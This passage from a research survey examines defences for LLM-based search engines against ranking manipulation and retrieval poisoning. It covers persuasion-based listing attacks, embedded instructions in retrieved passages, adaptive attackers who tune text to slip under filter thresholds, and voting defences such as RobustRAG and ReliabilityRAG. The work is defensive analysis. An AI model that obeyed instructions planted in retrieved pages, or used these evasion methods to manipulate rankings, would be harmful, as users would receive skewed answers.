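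The false positives also show how hard it is to set a threshold from a small sample. Li and colleagues' threshold, the 99th percentile of 120 honest pages, should have flagged about 1% of honest pages in the test, but it flagged 4.5%. With 120 pages, the 99th percentile depends on the two or three most surprising ones. The test is also fairly small, because the nine honest pages for each query recur in all seven of that query's instances. The 252 flags therefore come from 36 of 792 distinct pages.

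### A rule about persuasion

Perplexity, grammar and word counts all concern the form of a text, and a capable language model can produce almost any form. The October 2026 version of SCI-Defense instead uses a criterion based on the text's purpose. Yu and colleagues reason that a listing has to give the ranking model a reason to put it first, so the argument for the product should reveal the attack. This criterion also assumes that there is something every attack needs.

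The language model that scores the five persuasion devices also receives the names of the competing products. Its prompt describes an ordinary use of each device that should score low and a manipulative use that should score high. The model does not check whether any claim is true. The last two columns of the table show recall on the CORE attacks after removing one device from the score.

| Device | Ordinary use | Manipulative use | Recall without it, reasoning attacks | Recall without it, review attacks |
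|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | One certificate, plainly stated | A stack of expert endorsements | 89.6% | 96.2% |
| Social proof | A star rating and review count | Claims that everyone is switching | 89.6% | 96.2% |
| Urgency | Delivery times | Pressure to order before stock runs out | 89.6% | 96.2% |
| Comparative claims | A neutral comparison of features | Disparagement of a named rival | 76.9% | 94.6% |
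| Guided narrative | A description of the product | Steps that lead to a verdict | 58.7% | 40.1% |

Under the scoring formula given earlier, a listing's highest device score almost always determines whether it is flagged. The model scores devices in steps of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.55 in practice flags any listing with a device at 0.8 or higher. A device scored that high in 92.9% of the attacks and 0.89% of the honest texts. Changing the weights of the five devices made almost no difference, but recall fell to 4–5% when Yu and colleagues used the weighted sum alone.

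Two narrow gates target attacks that don't rely on argument. The perplexity gate flags a listing if perplexity exceeds 20,000 in any ten-token window. The relevance gate compares a listing with its competitors and checks for an unusual density of query words, specifications and use cases, for unusual closeness to the query, and for rating claims that contradict the product's actual rating. Neither gate increased recall on the CORE attacks.

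Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 of these attacks. Half were reasoning attacks, which append a step-by-step analysis that ends with the target, and half were review attacks, which append a customer's story. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the review attacks, and flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It also stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. The same kind of perplexity filter alone, set for a similar false positive rate, caught 2.8% of the reasoning attacks and 5.4% of the review attacks.

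A much simpler rule, flagging every text longer than 3,437 characters, did nearly as well. It caught 87.2% of reasoning attacks and 80.2% of review attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. But the persuasion score measures more than length. Among texts of equal length, its AUC stayed between 0.88 and 0.98, while the length rule fell close to chance at either end of the range of lengths where attacks and honest texts overlap.

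### How independent the rule is of the attacks

The CORE results are weaker evidence for fixed rules than the high recall suggests, because the rule's designers knew the attack well. SCI-Defense shares three of its four authors with the paper that introduced CORE. It cites that paper for two devices, comparative claims and guided narrative, and these are the only devices whose removal lowers recall on CORE. Both also draw on older research into advertising, deception or persuasion, so they don't just describe one attack, but CORE was still hardly an unseen family for this rule.

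A handwritten rule can overfit badly to one style of attack, even though it involves no training. The CORE paper published 20 text patterns for detecting its attacks, including common words such as "first", "then" and "step". Yu and colleagues found that these patterns caught 88.9% of reasoning attacks but only 34.4% of review attacks, and flagged 19.6% of honest texts.

Yu and colleagues also changed the design once after seeing test results. An earlier version of SCI-Defense, which caught 81.4% of reasoning attacks and 71.4% of review attacks, included a measure of how similar a listing was to its competitors. They removed the measure after a planned comparison. The version without it also did much better on separate validation data, so the change probably did not inflate the results much. They disclose the change and report both versions.

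They also list a company, TopCited.ai, among their affiliations and say that SCI-Defense already runs in production there. This gives them a commercial interest in good results, although they report the system's failures in unusual detail.

A rule applied by a language model is less fixed than a formula. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and scored them, so it may have recognised its own style of argument. Replacing it as judge with the larger GPT-4o left 98.9% of decisions unchanged, but both models come from the same family. The wording of the prompt mattered more. When Yu and colleagues rephrased it several times, only 71.7% of the texts received the same decision under every version.

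### From shopping to web passages

Most of the test used Amazon product listings, but a sixth of the attacks targeted web passages on subjects such as health, law and history. The attack method, models and thresholds were the same.

| Material | Recall, reasoning attacks | Recall, review attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon listings | 97.5% | 100% |
| Web passages | 50.0% | 77.1% |

Web passages account for 70 of the 82 attacks that SCI-Defense missed. An argument for an informational passage sounds less like a sales pitch and has fewer rivals to criticise. On average, the missed attacks scored 0.17 on comparative claims and 0.57 on guided narrative, compared with 0.69 and 0.82 for all attacks. A rule with no trained parameters can therefore still fit one setting closely, because the people who wrote it based their description of manipulation on that setting.

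The size of the drop is uncertain. The web test has only 96 queries, and the target was already in the top three for 63.5% of them without any attack. CORE stops revising its text once the target ranks first, so many of these attacks may have needed little persuasion. Only 30 attacks lifted their target into the top three. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would have caught 55% of all the missed attacks, with an overall false positive rate of 2.5%.

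### Attacks that do not argue

Yu and colleagues then froze every threshold and tried the filters on attacks that work in other ways, a better test of whether the rule carries over. They applied nine rewriting strategies from the original GEO method to product descriptions, treating five as manipulation and four as honest changes of style. They also had a language model with no access to the defence write six kinds of short text to append to listings. They then ran the filters on 1,776 published prompts from StealthRank, an attack that optimises strings to raise a product's rank while keeping them fairly fluent.

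| Attack | What it adds | Flagged | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEO: quotations | Invented expert quotes | 69.8% | Raises the authority score sharply |
| GEO: sources | Invented citations | 12.7% | Raises authority, but seldom to 0.8 |
| GEO: statistics | Made-up numbers | 2.7% | Counts only as weak social proof |
| GEO: authoritative tone | Words of certainty | 2.1% | Counts only as mild pressure |
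| GEO: keyword stuffing | Query words | 1.9% | Uses no persuasion device |
| Authority injection | Invented certificates and endorsements | 100% | Uses a listed device openly |
| Fake social proof | Invented ratings and crowds | 100% | Uses a listed device openly |
| Specification amplification | Implausible performance figures | 30.8% | Inflates more than it argues |
| Hybrid stealth | Several devices, used gently | 25.8% | No single device stands out |
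| SEO stuffing | Blocks of query terms | 25.0% | Little persuasion; the relevance gate catches some |
| Use-case saturation | A list of every possible user | 0.8% | No device, and the relevance gate stays silent |
| StealthRank | Optimised strings | 22% | No persuasion; the perplexity threshold is too high |

The two perfect scores are the least informative results in the table. The instructions for those attacks call for invented endorsements and crowds, which are almost exactly what the model looks for when it follows the rubric. The scores show that the model can apply the rubric, but give little evidence of how it would handle attacks that the rubric's authors did not anticipate.

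The GEO results are more useful because Yu and colleagues wrote down their expectations beforehand. They expected the rule to catch invented quotations, invented sources, added statistics and an authoritative tone. It caught most of the quotations but few of the sources, and missed nearly all of the other two. People can read a fixed rule, but even its designers may misjudge what it will catch. Yu and colleagues were right about the four honest changes of style, which the rule flagged only 1.7% of the time.

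Many of the missed attacks did little harm in this test. GEO rewrites put their target in the top three for 7–9% of queries, compared with 7.1% for the original descriptions. But GEO is meant to win citations in a written answer, which Yu and colleagues did not measure. The six appended texts were somewhat more effective. SEO stuffing, the most effective, improved the target's rank for 36.7% of queries. Of the 40 appended texts that lifted their target into the top three, SCI-Defense stopped 15.

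Use-case saturation shows the gap in the rule most clearly. The camera seller could write that the camera suits students, parents, hikers, wedding photographers and anyone else who might search for one. This text disparages nobody and gives no verdict, yet attacks of this kind improved the target's rank for 17.5% of queries. Evidently, not every attack needs persuasion.

The StealthRank result has a different cause. Perplexity separated these strings from honest descriptions fairly well (AUC 0.92), but the threshold of 20,000 came from other product data that contained no such strings. A threshold of about 8,757 would have given a false positive rate of 1% on the new data and caught between 23% and 63% of the strings, depending on the model used to create them. An operator could correct the threshold using only honest pages, so this is a much smaller obstacle than having no examples of a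 new attack.

An attacker who knows a fixed rule can also write text that scores just below its threshold. Yu and colleagues approximated this by shortening CORE texts until the listings did not exceed honest ones in length. The shortened attacks reached the top three in 17.5–19% of cases, compared with 51% for full-length attacks, but 172 of the 197 that succeeded escaped detection. A more determined seller could revise a text until no device scored above 0.7. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but leave a full test to future work.

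A fixed rule can use how often an item is retrieved instead of judging its text. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) flags items that a search system retrieves for unusually many unrelated queries. In two image collections, reviewing the top 0.2% of items found 90% of the planted ones. A scan across all topics missed items aimed at a single topic, but a scan restricted to that topic found them. Habler and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt.

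## The view that a defence should not have to recognise the attack

On a fourth view, an operator should limit how much any single page can affect the answer, whatever the page contains. Learned filters and fixed rules both try to tell manipulated pages from legitimate ones. Proponents of this view consider that the wrong goal, because an attacker can keep changing what a manipulated page looks like.

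### Why held-out attacks set no lower limit

The argument starts from the fact that held-out attack families are published methods, fixed before the defence existed or at least designed without knowledge of it. Testing a frozen defence on attacks published later, as suggested earlier, only partly solves this problem, because those attacks would be new but still not aimed at that defence.

Real attackers can respond to a defence, as the camera seller would by redrafting a page until the engine cites it. If $H$ is the set of held-out attacks and $A$ is everything the seller could try, including those in $H$, then

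$$\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in H}\mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

A held-out test measures only how often the held-out attacks succeed. If the best of them succeeds 6% of the time, the seller's best attack succeeds at least that often, but the test gives no upper limit. Good results on held-out families therefore don't guarantee any minimum performance against someone who adapts to the defence.

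This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in practice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, found that attacks that evolved against a search agent's defences usually reduced its accuracy more than static attacks did, though their success rate was often lower than the strongest static attack's.

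The first of these results concerns jailbreaks and prompt injection, not search ranking. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

The best reply to the argument is that many people who manipulate search results are probably small sellers who copy a published method or buy a cheap tool, and never check which defence they face. Suppose 1,000 sellers manipulate their pages, and half of them would succeed without a defence. Suppose also that a defence cuts the success rate to 6% for the 950 who don't adapt, while the 50 who do adapt succeed 90% of the time. Total successes would fall from 500 to 102, so the defence would be worth having even though it rarely stops the sellers who adapt.

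These figures are invented, and there seems to be no good estimate of how many manipulators adapt. The share is also unlikely to stay fixed. One of the 50 could sell the adapted method to the other 950, and businesses already pay for help with their visibility in chatbots. Static transfer probably helps reduce the total amount of manipulation, but that benefit may not last, and it does little for an operator who needs a particular medical or financial answer to be right.

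### Isolating pages and counting votes

A generative search engine normally gives the language model all the selected pages at once, so an instruction on one page can change how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by isolation. The model answers the query separately from each page, or from each small group of pages, without seeing the rest. A second step, aggregation, combines the answers. A malicious page can completely control its own answer but can't alter the answers from other pages.

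The simplest form of aggregation is a majority vote. Suppose someone asks which type of memory card a camera takes, and the model reads ten pages one at a time. Seven pages give SD, two give CFexpress, and one gives no answer.

Let $a$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $b$ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who can replace $k$ pages does the most damage by replacing pages that support the leader with pages that support the runner-up. Each replacement takes one vote from the leader and gives one to its rival, so the leader still wins if

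$$a-k>b+k\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a-b>2k$$

SD leads by five votes here. It still wins five to four after two replacements, but it loses four to five after three. Even if all ten pages had agreed, the result would hold for at most four replacements, since a fifth would produce a tie.

Xiang and colleagues mainly study a slightly different attack, in which new pages enter the results and push out the lowest-ranked ones. The leader must then lead by more than $k$ votes among the remaining pages. This condition is the same as before if all the pages pushed out supported the leader, but easier to meet if any didn't. For example, if the three lowest-ranked pages were the two CFexpress pages and the one without an answer, three malicious pages would still lose by seven votes to three.

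The derivation holds whether the malicious pages use stuffed keywords, hidden instructions or a method nobody has invented yet, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. There are no seen and held-out families of attack, so there is no transfer gap to measure. The operator has to assume a limit on the number of malicious pages, but nothing about the kind of attack.

The same reasoning applies to a result the operator has already seen. If the winner leads by five votes and at most two of the ten pages are malicious, the original pages would have given the same winner. That doesn't make the winner correct, because the honest pages could all be wrong.

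Free-text answers are harder to count, because "SD" and "it takes an SD card" are different strings. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per page, and drops those whose counts fall below a threshold. The model then answers the query from the remaining keywords alone.

To see how this can give a guarantee, suppose nine honest pages and one malicious page all produce answers. With the settings for short answers, a keyword must then appear in at least two answers to be kept. Keywords in two or more honest answers are always kept, and keywords in none are always dropped, because the malicious page supplies only one answer. The attacker can therefore control only whether keywords in exactly one honest answer are kept. The certification procedure generates an answer for every combination of these keywords and certifies the query if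 the worst answer is correct.

For longer answers, RobustRAG can combine the model's predictions one token at a time. Each page contributes a probability between 0 and 1 for each possible next token, so one malicious page can change the difference between two tokens' totals by at most 1.

### What the guarantees cover

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, and on Natural Questions. They used 100 queries from each and retrieved ten passages per query with Google Search. The table shows accuracy in per cent with Llama-2-7B as the answering model. RobustRAG used majority voting for multiple choice and keywords for the other two tests. The attack in the third and fifth columns is one passage with an embedded instruction. The last column gives the share of queries certified against any single malicious passage.

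| Test | No defence, no attack | No defence, attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79 | – | 78 | – | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57 | 2 | 56 | 55 | 31 |

Across both aggregation methods and the two main models, certified accuracy was 31–38% on RealtimeQA short answers and 26–36% on Natural Questions. It was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers to count.

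In the two short-answer tests above, the guarantee covers only a little over half of the queries that RobustRAG answers correctly without an attack. The others may also be safe, since the procedure withholds the guarantee whenever it can't rule out a wrong answer. But the high accuracy under attack doesn't prove that they are, because it was measured against a fixed attack and is open to the same objection as any other static test. Only the certified figures apply to adaptive attackers, and only when at most one of the ten passages is malicious. With five, the guarantee covers no queries.

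RobustRAG seems to reduce accuracy very little in these results, but later tests were less favourable. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own defence, designed for web search. Three of the six authors had also worked on RobustRAG, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The table gives accuracy in per cent with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages. In the attacked runs, one of the passages contains an embedded instruction.

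| Defence | RealtimeQA, no attack | Attack ranked first | Attack ranked tenth | Natural Questions, no attack | Attack ranked first | Attack ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 49 | 64 | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

In this test, RobustRAG lost about six points when there was no attack. With Mistral-7B, it lost eight points on RealtimeQA and almost ten on Natural Questions, whereas Xiang and colleagues had reported a gain of two points on RealtimeQA with a Mistral model of the same size. The results may differ partly because the earlier test accepted any response that contained the reference answer, while the later one had GPT-4o judge whether the response was correct. The loss was much larger for short biographies, which are hard to write from a list of common keywords.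 With GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG's quality score on these was 61.2, compared with 81.0 for the undefended system.

### Keeping the pages that agree

ReliabilityRAG avoids much of this loss by using the votes to choose pages rather than to write the answer. The model first answers from each page separately, and the system drops pages that yield "I don't know". A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the answering model reads those pages in full. If several sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.

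Suppose seven honest pages agree on SD and three malicious ones give CFexpress. If the second model detects every contradiction, any set that includes a malicious page must exclude all the honest ones, so it can contain at most three pages, and the system selects the seven honest pages instead. With perfect detection, the system selects exactly the honest pages whenever they agree with one another and outnumber the malicious ones.

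The guarantee for imperfect detection is harder to apply. It allows up to a fifth of the pages to be malicious and holds only when there are enough pages. But the permitted rate of false contradictions between honest pages falls as their number grows. It must be below about 6% for eight honest pages and below about 0.6% for eighty. Shen and colleagues therefore also ran simulations in which the system wrongly found contradictions in 5% of pairs of honest pages and missed 20% or 40% of the real contradictions. The system rarely selected a malicious page until more than about three pages in ten were malicious.

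ReliabilityRAG thus still has to recognise disagreement between answers. This signal is much less specific than the style of an attack, but an attacker can try to interfere with it. Shen and colleagues tested one attack aimed at the contradiction check. When the malicious page ranked first, the attack raised the share of queries in which the system selected it from 61.4% to 72.4%, though accuracy did not fall. They acknowledge that a single adaptive attack is not a thorough test.

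The 61.4% is worrying in itself because it comes from an ordinary attack. It applies to a version of ReliabilityRAG for longer lists, which draws 20 samples of two pages each from the top 50, favouring higher-ranked pages, and compares their answers. The first page has about 10% of the total weight, and at that weight the theory gives at least a 97.9% chance that most samples contain no malicious page. But many of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, and samples without an answer are dropped, so those containing the malicious page can make up much of what is left.

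The same malicious page remained in the selected set for only 0.8% of queries when it ranked fiftieth. Shen and colleagues think this reliance on rank is reasonable because search engines have spent decades making the top positions hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues do not treat rank as reliable, because attackers can manipulate it. Relying on rank may be sensible for ordinary misinformation, but it is much riskier when the attack aims to raise a page's rank.

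*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of majority. The system forms every group of a chosen size from the retrieved texts and represents each group as a vector. It looks for the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors, then passes on a weighted average of that group's texts. Most groups must therefore be free of poisoned text. For example, ten texts form 45 groups of two. If two texts are poisoned, 28 groups are clean, which is a majority, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are clean.

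On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and an attack success rate of 1%. Their theorem limits how far an attack can move the final vector, but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A small move could still change the answer from SD to CFexpress if the two have similar vectors. The system is designed for planted texts, not embedded instructions.

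### Where there is nothing to vote on

These defences work best when a question has one correct answer and many pages give it independently, as with the memory-card question. A vote could also help against the well-written falsehoods that Zheng and colleagues planted. But many searches have no single correct answer, or too few pages that give it independently.

Even for factual questions, there may be few votes to count. Shen and colleagues found that the correct answer appeared word for word in only 26% of the retrieved passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three passages in ten. It takes at least three unanimous votes to survive one replacement. The passages were short search snippets, often cut off, so full pages would probably contain the answer more often. For multi-page attacks, they replaced the passages that lacked the answer with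 rephrased copies of ones that had it, so those results don't show how the defence copes with a shortage of useful pages.

RobustRAG's keyword method has a related weakness when few pages answer the question. Its threshold for short answers is a fifth of the number of pages that give an answer, up to three. If only five pages answer, the threshold is one vote, so a single malicious page can get its keyword accepted. This may partly explain why attacks on the keyword method still succeeded in 9–15% of short-answer tests. In a data void, such as the question about hot-dog champions, there may be no honest votes.

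The votes also have to be independent. Ten pages that repeat one press release provide only one piece of evidence, and a seller can set up several sites that appear unrelated. The strongest attack in Chen, Ren and colleagues' main test placed three fake pages in the results. With ten votes, an answer would need to lead by at least seven to be sure of surviving three replacements. The operator usually can't check whether the number of malicious pages is within the assumed limit, because that would require recognising them.

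Questions about which product to buy are harder still. Shen and colleagues give the example of a search for the best-selling sedan in the United States, which has a factual answer that a false page would contradict. The best camera for a beginner is a matter of judgement, so ten honest pages might recommend ten different cameras. No camera would then have a lead or reach the two-vote threshold in RobustRAG's keyword method, and the model would have to fall back on what it already knew. If a seller controlled two of the ten pages, its camera could easily be the only one to reach the threshold.

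ReliabilityRAG has a similar problem. If its second model labels different recommendations as contradictory, every consistent set contains just one page, and the system selects the page in first place because it favours higher ranks. A seller who had manipulated their page into first place would then supply the whole answer. If the second model instead labels the recommendations as compatible, the system keeps all ten pages, including the manipulated one. Shen and colleagues recognise that some queries have no consistent majority, and suggest presenting several views or asking the user to clarify. Product search is harder because each listing describes a different product, so there is no shared claim to vote on.

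Voting also does little when the harm is in which page the engine cites. The fluent rewrites that GEO Defender is meant to stop leave a page's facts unchanged. If the camera seller's page correctly says that the camera takes SD cards, it agrees with the majority, and ReliabilityRAG would not remove it for disagreeing. The rewrite can still lead the engine to cite that page instead of a better one.

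RobustRAG's keyword method writes its final answer without the pages, so an engine that used it would have to add citations afterwards. If the engine cited the most authoritative-looking page among those that agreed, it could end up citing the rewritten page again. Voting can limit a page's influence on what the answer says, but the engine would need a separate rule to limit the page's influence on which source is cited.

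## How different the new attack is from the known ones

The experiments behind the four views used different attacks as well as different defences. The 2023 classifiers mostly failed, but they were trained on one kind of small edit and tested on another. GEO Defender mostly succeeded, but the four attacks it was tested on were all fluent rewrites of a page, like the three it was trained on. The reported results may therefore depend less on the defence than on how much the test attacks differ from the training attacks.

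### A limit on the error

Training a classifier on one kind of data and using it on another is known as domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from some users' email and then has to work for a new user. In search, the source $S$ would be a mix of honest pages and known attacks, and the target $T$ a mix of honest pages and the new attack. Leaving out sampling error, any classifier $h$ satisfies

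$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the share of source pages that the classifier gets wrong.

The second term is half the divergence between the two sets. Any two classifiers of the same type disagree on some fraction of the source pages and some fraction of the target pages, and the term is the largest difference between these fractions that any such pair can produce. It is large when two classifiers can agree about the known attacks but disagree about the new one, in which case training on the known attacks gives no basis for choosing between them.

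The third term, $\lambda$, concerns the best joint classifier, the one with the lowest total error on both sets. $\lambda$ is that total.

The bound follows from three inequalities. On the target, the error rate of $h$ is at most the joint classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source error rates.

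Suppose an operator trains a filter on keyword stuffing and considers two possible new attacks. Half the pages in each set are honest, and the numbers are invented.

| New attack | Source error | Half the divergence | Best joint classifier | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled strings | 2% | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Fluent rewriting | 2% | 30% | 10% | 42% |

For fluent rewriting, two filters might disagree on 5% of the source pages and 35% of the target pages, which gives the 30% difference. The filter's error rate could then be as high as 42%, which is little better than guessing. If all the errors were on manipulated pages, the filter would miss up to 84% of those pages, compared with up to 18% for garbled strings. These are worst cases, so the filter could fail when the distance is large but won't necessarily do so.

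The third term, $\lambda$, matters even when the distance is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a divergence of zero may not be enough if no single classifier does well on both sets. The well-written falsehoods that Zheng and colleagues planted are a likely example, since a filter that sees only the page might do badly even after training on them. Estimating $\lambda$ usually takes labelled examples of the new attack, which an operator facing it for the first time doesn't have.

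The divergence also depends on the type of classifier, because it is a maximum over pairs of that type. In the 2023 results, RoBERTa had an error of about 0.2% on PRADA, the attack it was trained on, and 49.9% on PAT. A version trained on all three attacks had an error of about 1% on each of these two, so $\lambda$ was at most about 2%. Half the divergence must then have been at least 48 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50 for sets that share the same honest half. But a grammar filter tuned on PRADA did almost equally well on both attacks, so the two may be close together for that type of defence.

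### Measuring the distance

Ben-David and colleagues also give a practical way to estimate a simpler version of the divergence. Mix pages from the two sets, train a classifier to tell which set each page came from, and convert its error $e$ into a distance:

$$\hat d=2\,(1-2e)$$

An error of 5% gives a distance of 1.8, and an error of 45% gives 0.2. Nobody has to label the pages as honest or manipulated to calculate this distance. The estimate is only a lower limit on the divergence in the bound, and that divergence is too hard to compute exactly for most classifiers.

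One test of this used classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. They were trained on reviews from other departments, such as books, and tested on clothing. Their error was higher when the training department was more distant from clothing. $\lambda$ was small here, since words of praise mean much the same in any department.

The distance is useful for comparisons but not for guaranteeing a maximum error rate, because the full theorem adds a term for sampling error. With 5,000 pages from each set and a linear classifier that uses 1,600 word counts, that term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data to calculate meaningful numerical limits.

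The theory also covers training on several sources. One version uses the distance between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources, which can be closer to the target than any single source is. This could partly explain why GEO Defender, which was trained on three methods, did better on new methods than classifiers trained on only one attack. The explanation holds only if a single classifier can work well on both the mixture and the new attack.

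For a linear classifier of the same size and a total distance of 0.715, the theory implies that an operator should drop the old examples after collecting about 3,130 labelled examples of the new attack. By then, the harm from the old examples being different outweighs the benefit of having more data. This threshold minimises the bound on the error, not the error itself, so the exact number shouldn't be taken too seriously.

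### Unforeseen attacks on images

Researchers have studied a similar problem in image recognition, where attackers alter a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. Most earlier tests of defences allowed only small changes to the pixels. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test called ImageNet-UA from attacks that classifiers had not encountered in training, including four new ones, and found that existing defences gave little protection.

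*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines the problem formally. Let $N(x)$ be all the versions of an input $x$ that an attacker can produce, including $x$ itself. The risk for a classifier $f$ is its average loss when the attacker always picks the worst version:

$$L_N(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ measures the loss. An attacker is unforeseen if they can produce every version that the designer planned for, and others as well. As with the adaptive seller discussed earlier, the extra options can't lower the risk. For example, if swapping words can get 10 out of 100 poor pages past a reranker, a seller who can also insert sentences can still get those 10 past it, and perhaps 30 more.

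Most held-out tests for search differ from the formal definition because they replace the known attack with a new one. A defence can do better on the new attack if that attack happens to be weak or easy to detect. Real sellers are closer to the formal definition, because they can still use old tricks after learning new ones, so testing combinations of old and new attacks would be more realistic.

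The image results don't carry over directly to text. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the attack, so the correct answer stays the same. That is a fair model of a reranker, which should ignore changes that add no merit, but a filter should respond to the alteration by flagging the page. Pixel changes can also be measured on a numerical scale, whereas adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Some edits also improve a page, so its correct rank may change. The image research is good evidence that protection against one kind of change need not extend to another, but it can't be used to estimate how large the gap is for web pages.

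### Search engines in public use

Search engines in public use provide a rough natural test because they face both old spam and newer tactics. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, four commercial (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo) and five open-source (Open WebUI, Khoj, Storm, Perplexica and GPT Researcher).

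To find real spam, they sent 11,800 search terms to Google and ran classifiers on the top 50 results for each. Their final sample has 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam page, 200 for each of five techniques. The techniques are keyword stuffing, link farms, redirection (sending visitors from a reputable site to the spammer's page), cloaking (showing search crawlers a different page from the one people see) and semantic confusion (hiding a promotion in copied legitimate text). They ran each query three times on each engine, making 27,000 requests in total.

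| Stage | What counts as a block | Average block rate | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the query | The engine does not search | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | The spam page is not among the results | 98.2% | 15 |
| Summarising | The answer does not cite the retrieved page | 85.2% | 2 |

The 98.2% that others quote from the study is the block rate at the retrieval stage alone. The headline figure of 99.78% combines all three stages:

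$$1-0.843\times0.018\times0.148\approx 0.9978$$

The average hides differences between engines. ChatGPT cited none of the spam pages. Multiplying the stage rates for Komo suggests that about 1.6% of all attacks and about 4.5% of semantic confusion attacks got through.

Much of this protection may come from misreading queries rather than recognising spam. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the queries, and in about 69% of those cases it had mistaken the query for a statement. So for more than half of all queries, a mistake unrelated to manipulation kept ChatGPT from searching. The same problem made agents in OpenClaw look safer than they were.

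The retrieval figure has a similar weakness. Chen, Hong and colleagues chose the spam pages because they ranked on Google for one exact query, but most of the engines rewrite queries before searching. When the researchers sent the rewritten queries back to Google, 98.16% failed to bring up the original spam page. Google had ranked all these pages for the original queries, so the change of wording alone removed nearly all of them. Legitimate pages would sometimes drop out too. An engine that picked ten of Google's top 50 pages at random would miss any given page, spam or not, 80% of the time.

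We also don't know what data the engines' makers used to build them, so we can't say whether these attacks were new to the engines. Researchers had described all five techniques by 2016, and search companies have probably seen many examples. If so, the 99.78% mostly measures performance on known attacks.

A second experiment used seven tactics based on what language-model search engines tend to rank highly. For example, pages that these engines ranked higher than Google did had 19% more separate blocks of text, so one tactic, segmented text, halved the average paragraph length. Another, rewritten-query stuffing, added phrases that an engine was predicted to use when rephrasing a question. The researchers built 450 test sites for different brands of the same kind of product: 50 for each tactic, 50 with no changes and 50 with semantic confusion. They asked each engine ten times for recommendations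 from the test sites' domain only. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the pages, which left seven engines.

The table gives each group's percentage share of the test pages that an engine retrieved. If the changes made no difference, each of the nine groups would have about 11%.

| Engine | No changes | Semantic confusion | Rewritten-query stuffing | Segmented text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.3 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 28.1 |
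| Komo | 8.3 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Open WebUI | 9.1 | 2.6 | 27.3 | 28.6 |
| Khoj | 12.4 | 3.5 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| Storm | 13.9 | 1.4 | 23.7 | 9.5 |
| Perplexica | 20.3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 45.6 |
| GPT Researcher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 65.2 |

Segmented text had at least twice the share that unchanged pages had on five of the seven engines. By these figures, rewritten-query stuffing did so on four, although Chen, Hong and colleagues count five. The groups are equal in size, so a doubled share means a doubled success rate. But the shares don't show what percentage of manipulated pages succeeded, so they can't be compared with the 99.78% to calculate a transfer gap.

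The old tactic never did better than making no changes, while the new ones usually did. The engines may handle familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones, but there are simpler explanations. Semantic confusion puts a promotion inside an unrelated news story, which is a poor match for a shopping question whether or not the engine detects the manipulation. Shorter paragraphs are arguably good writing, so an engine that favours them hasn't necessarily failed to detect manipulation. The searches also covered only one domain, so the test pages did not have to compete with the rest of the web.

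### Which attacks leave similar traces

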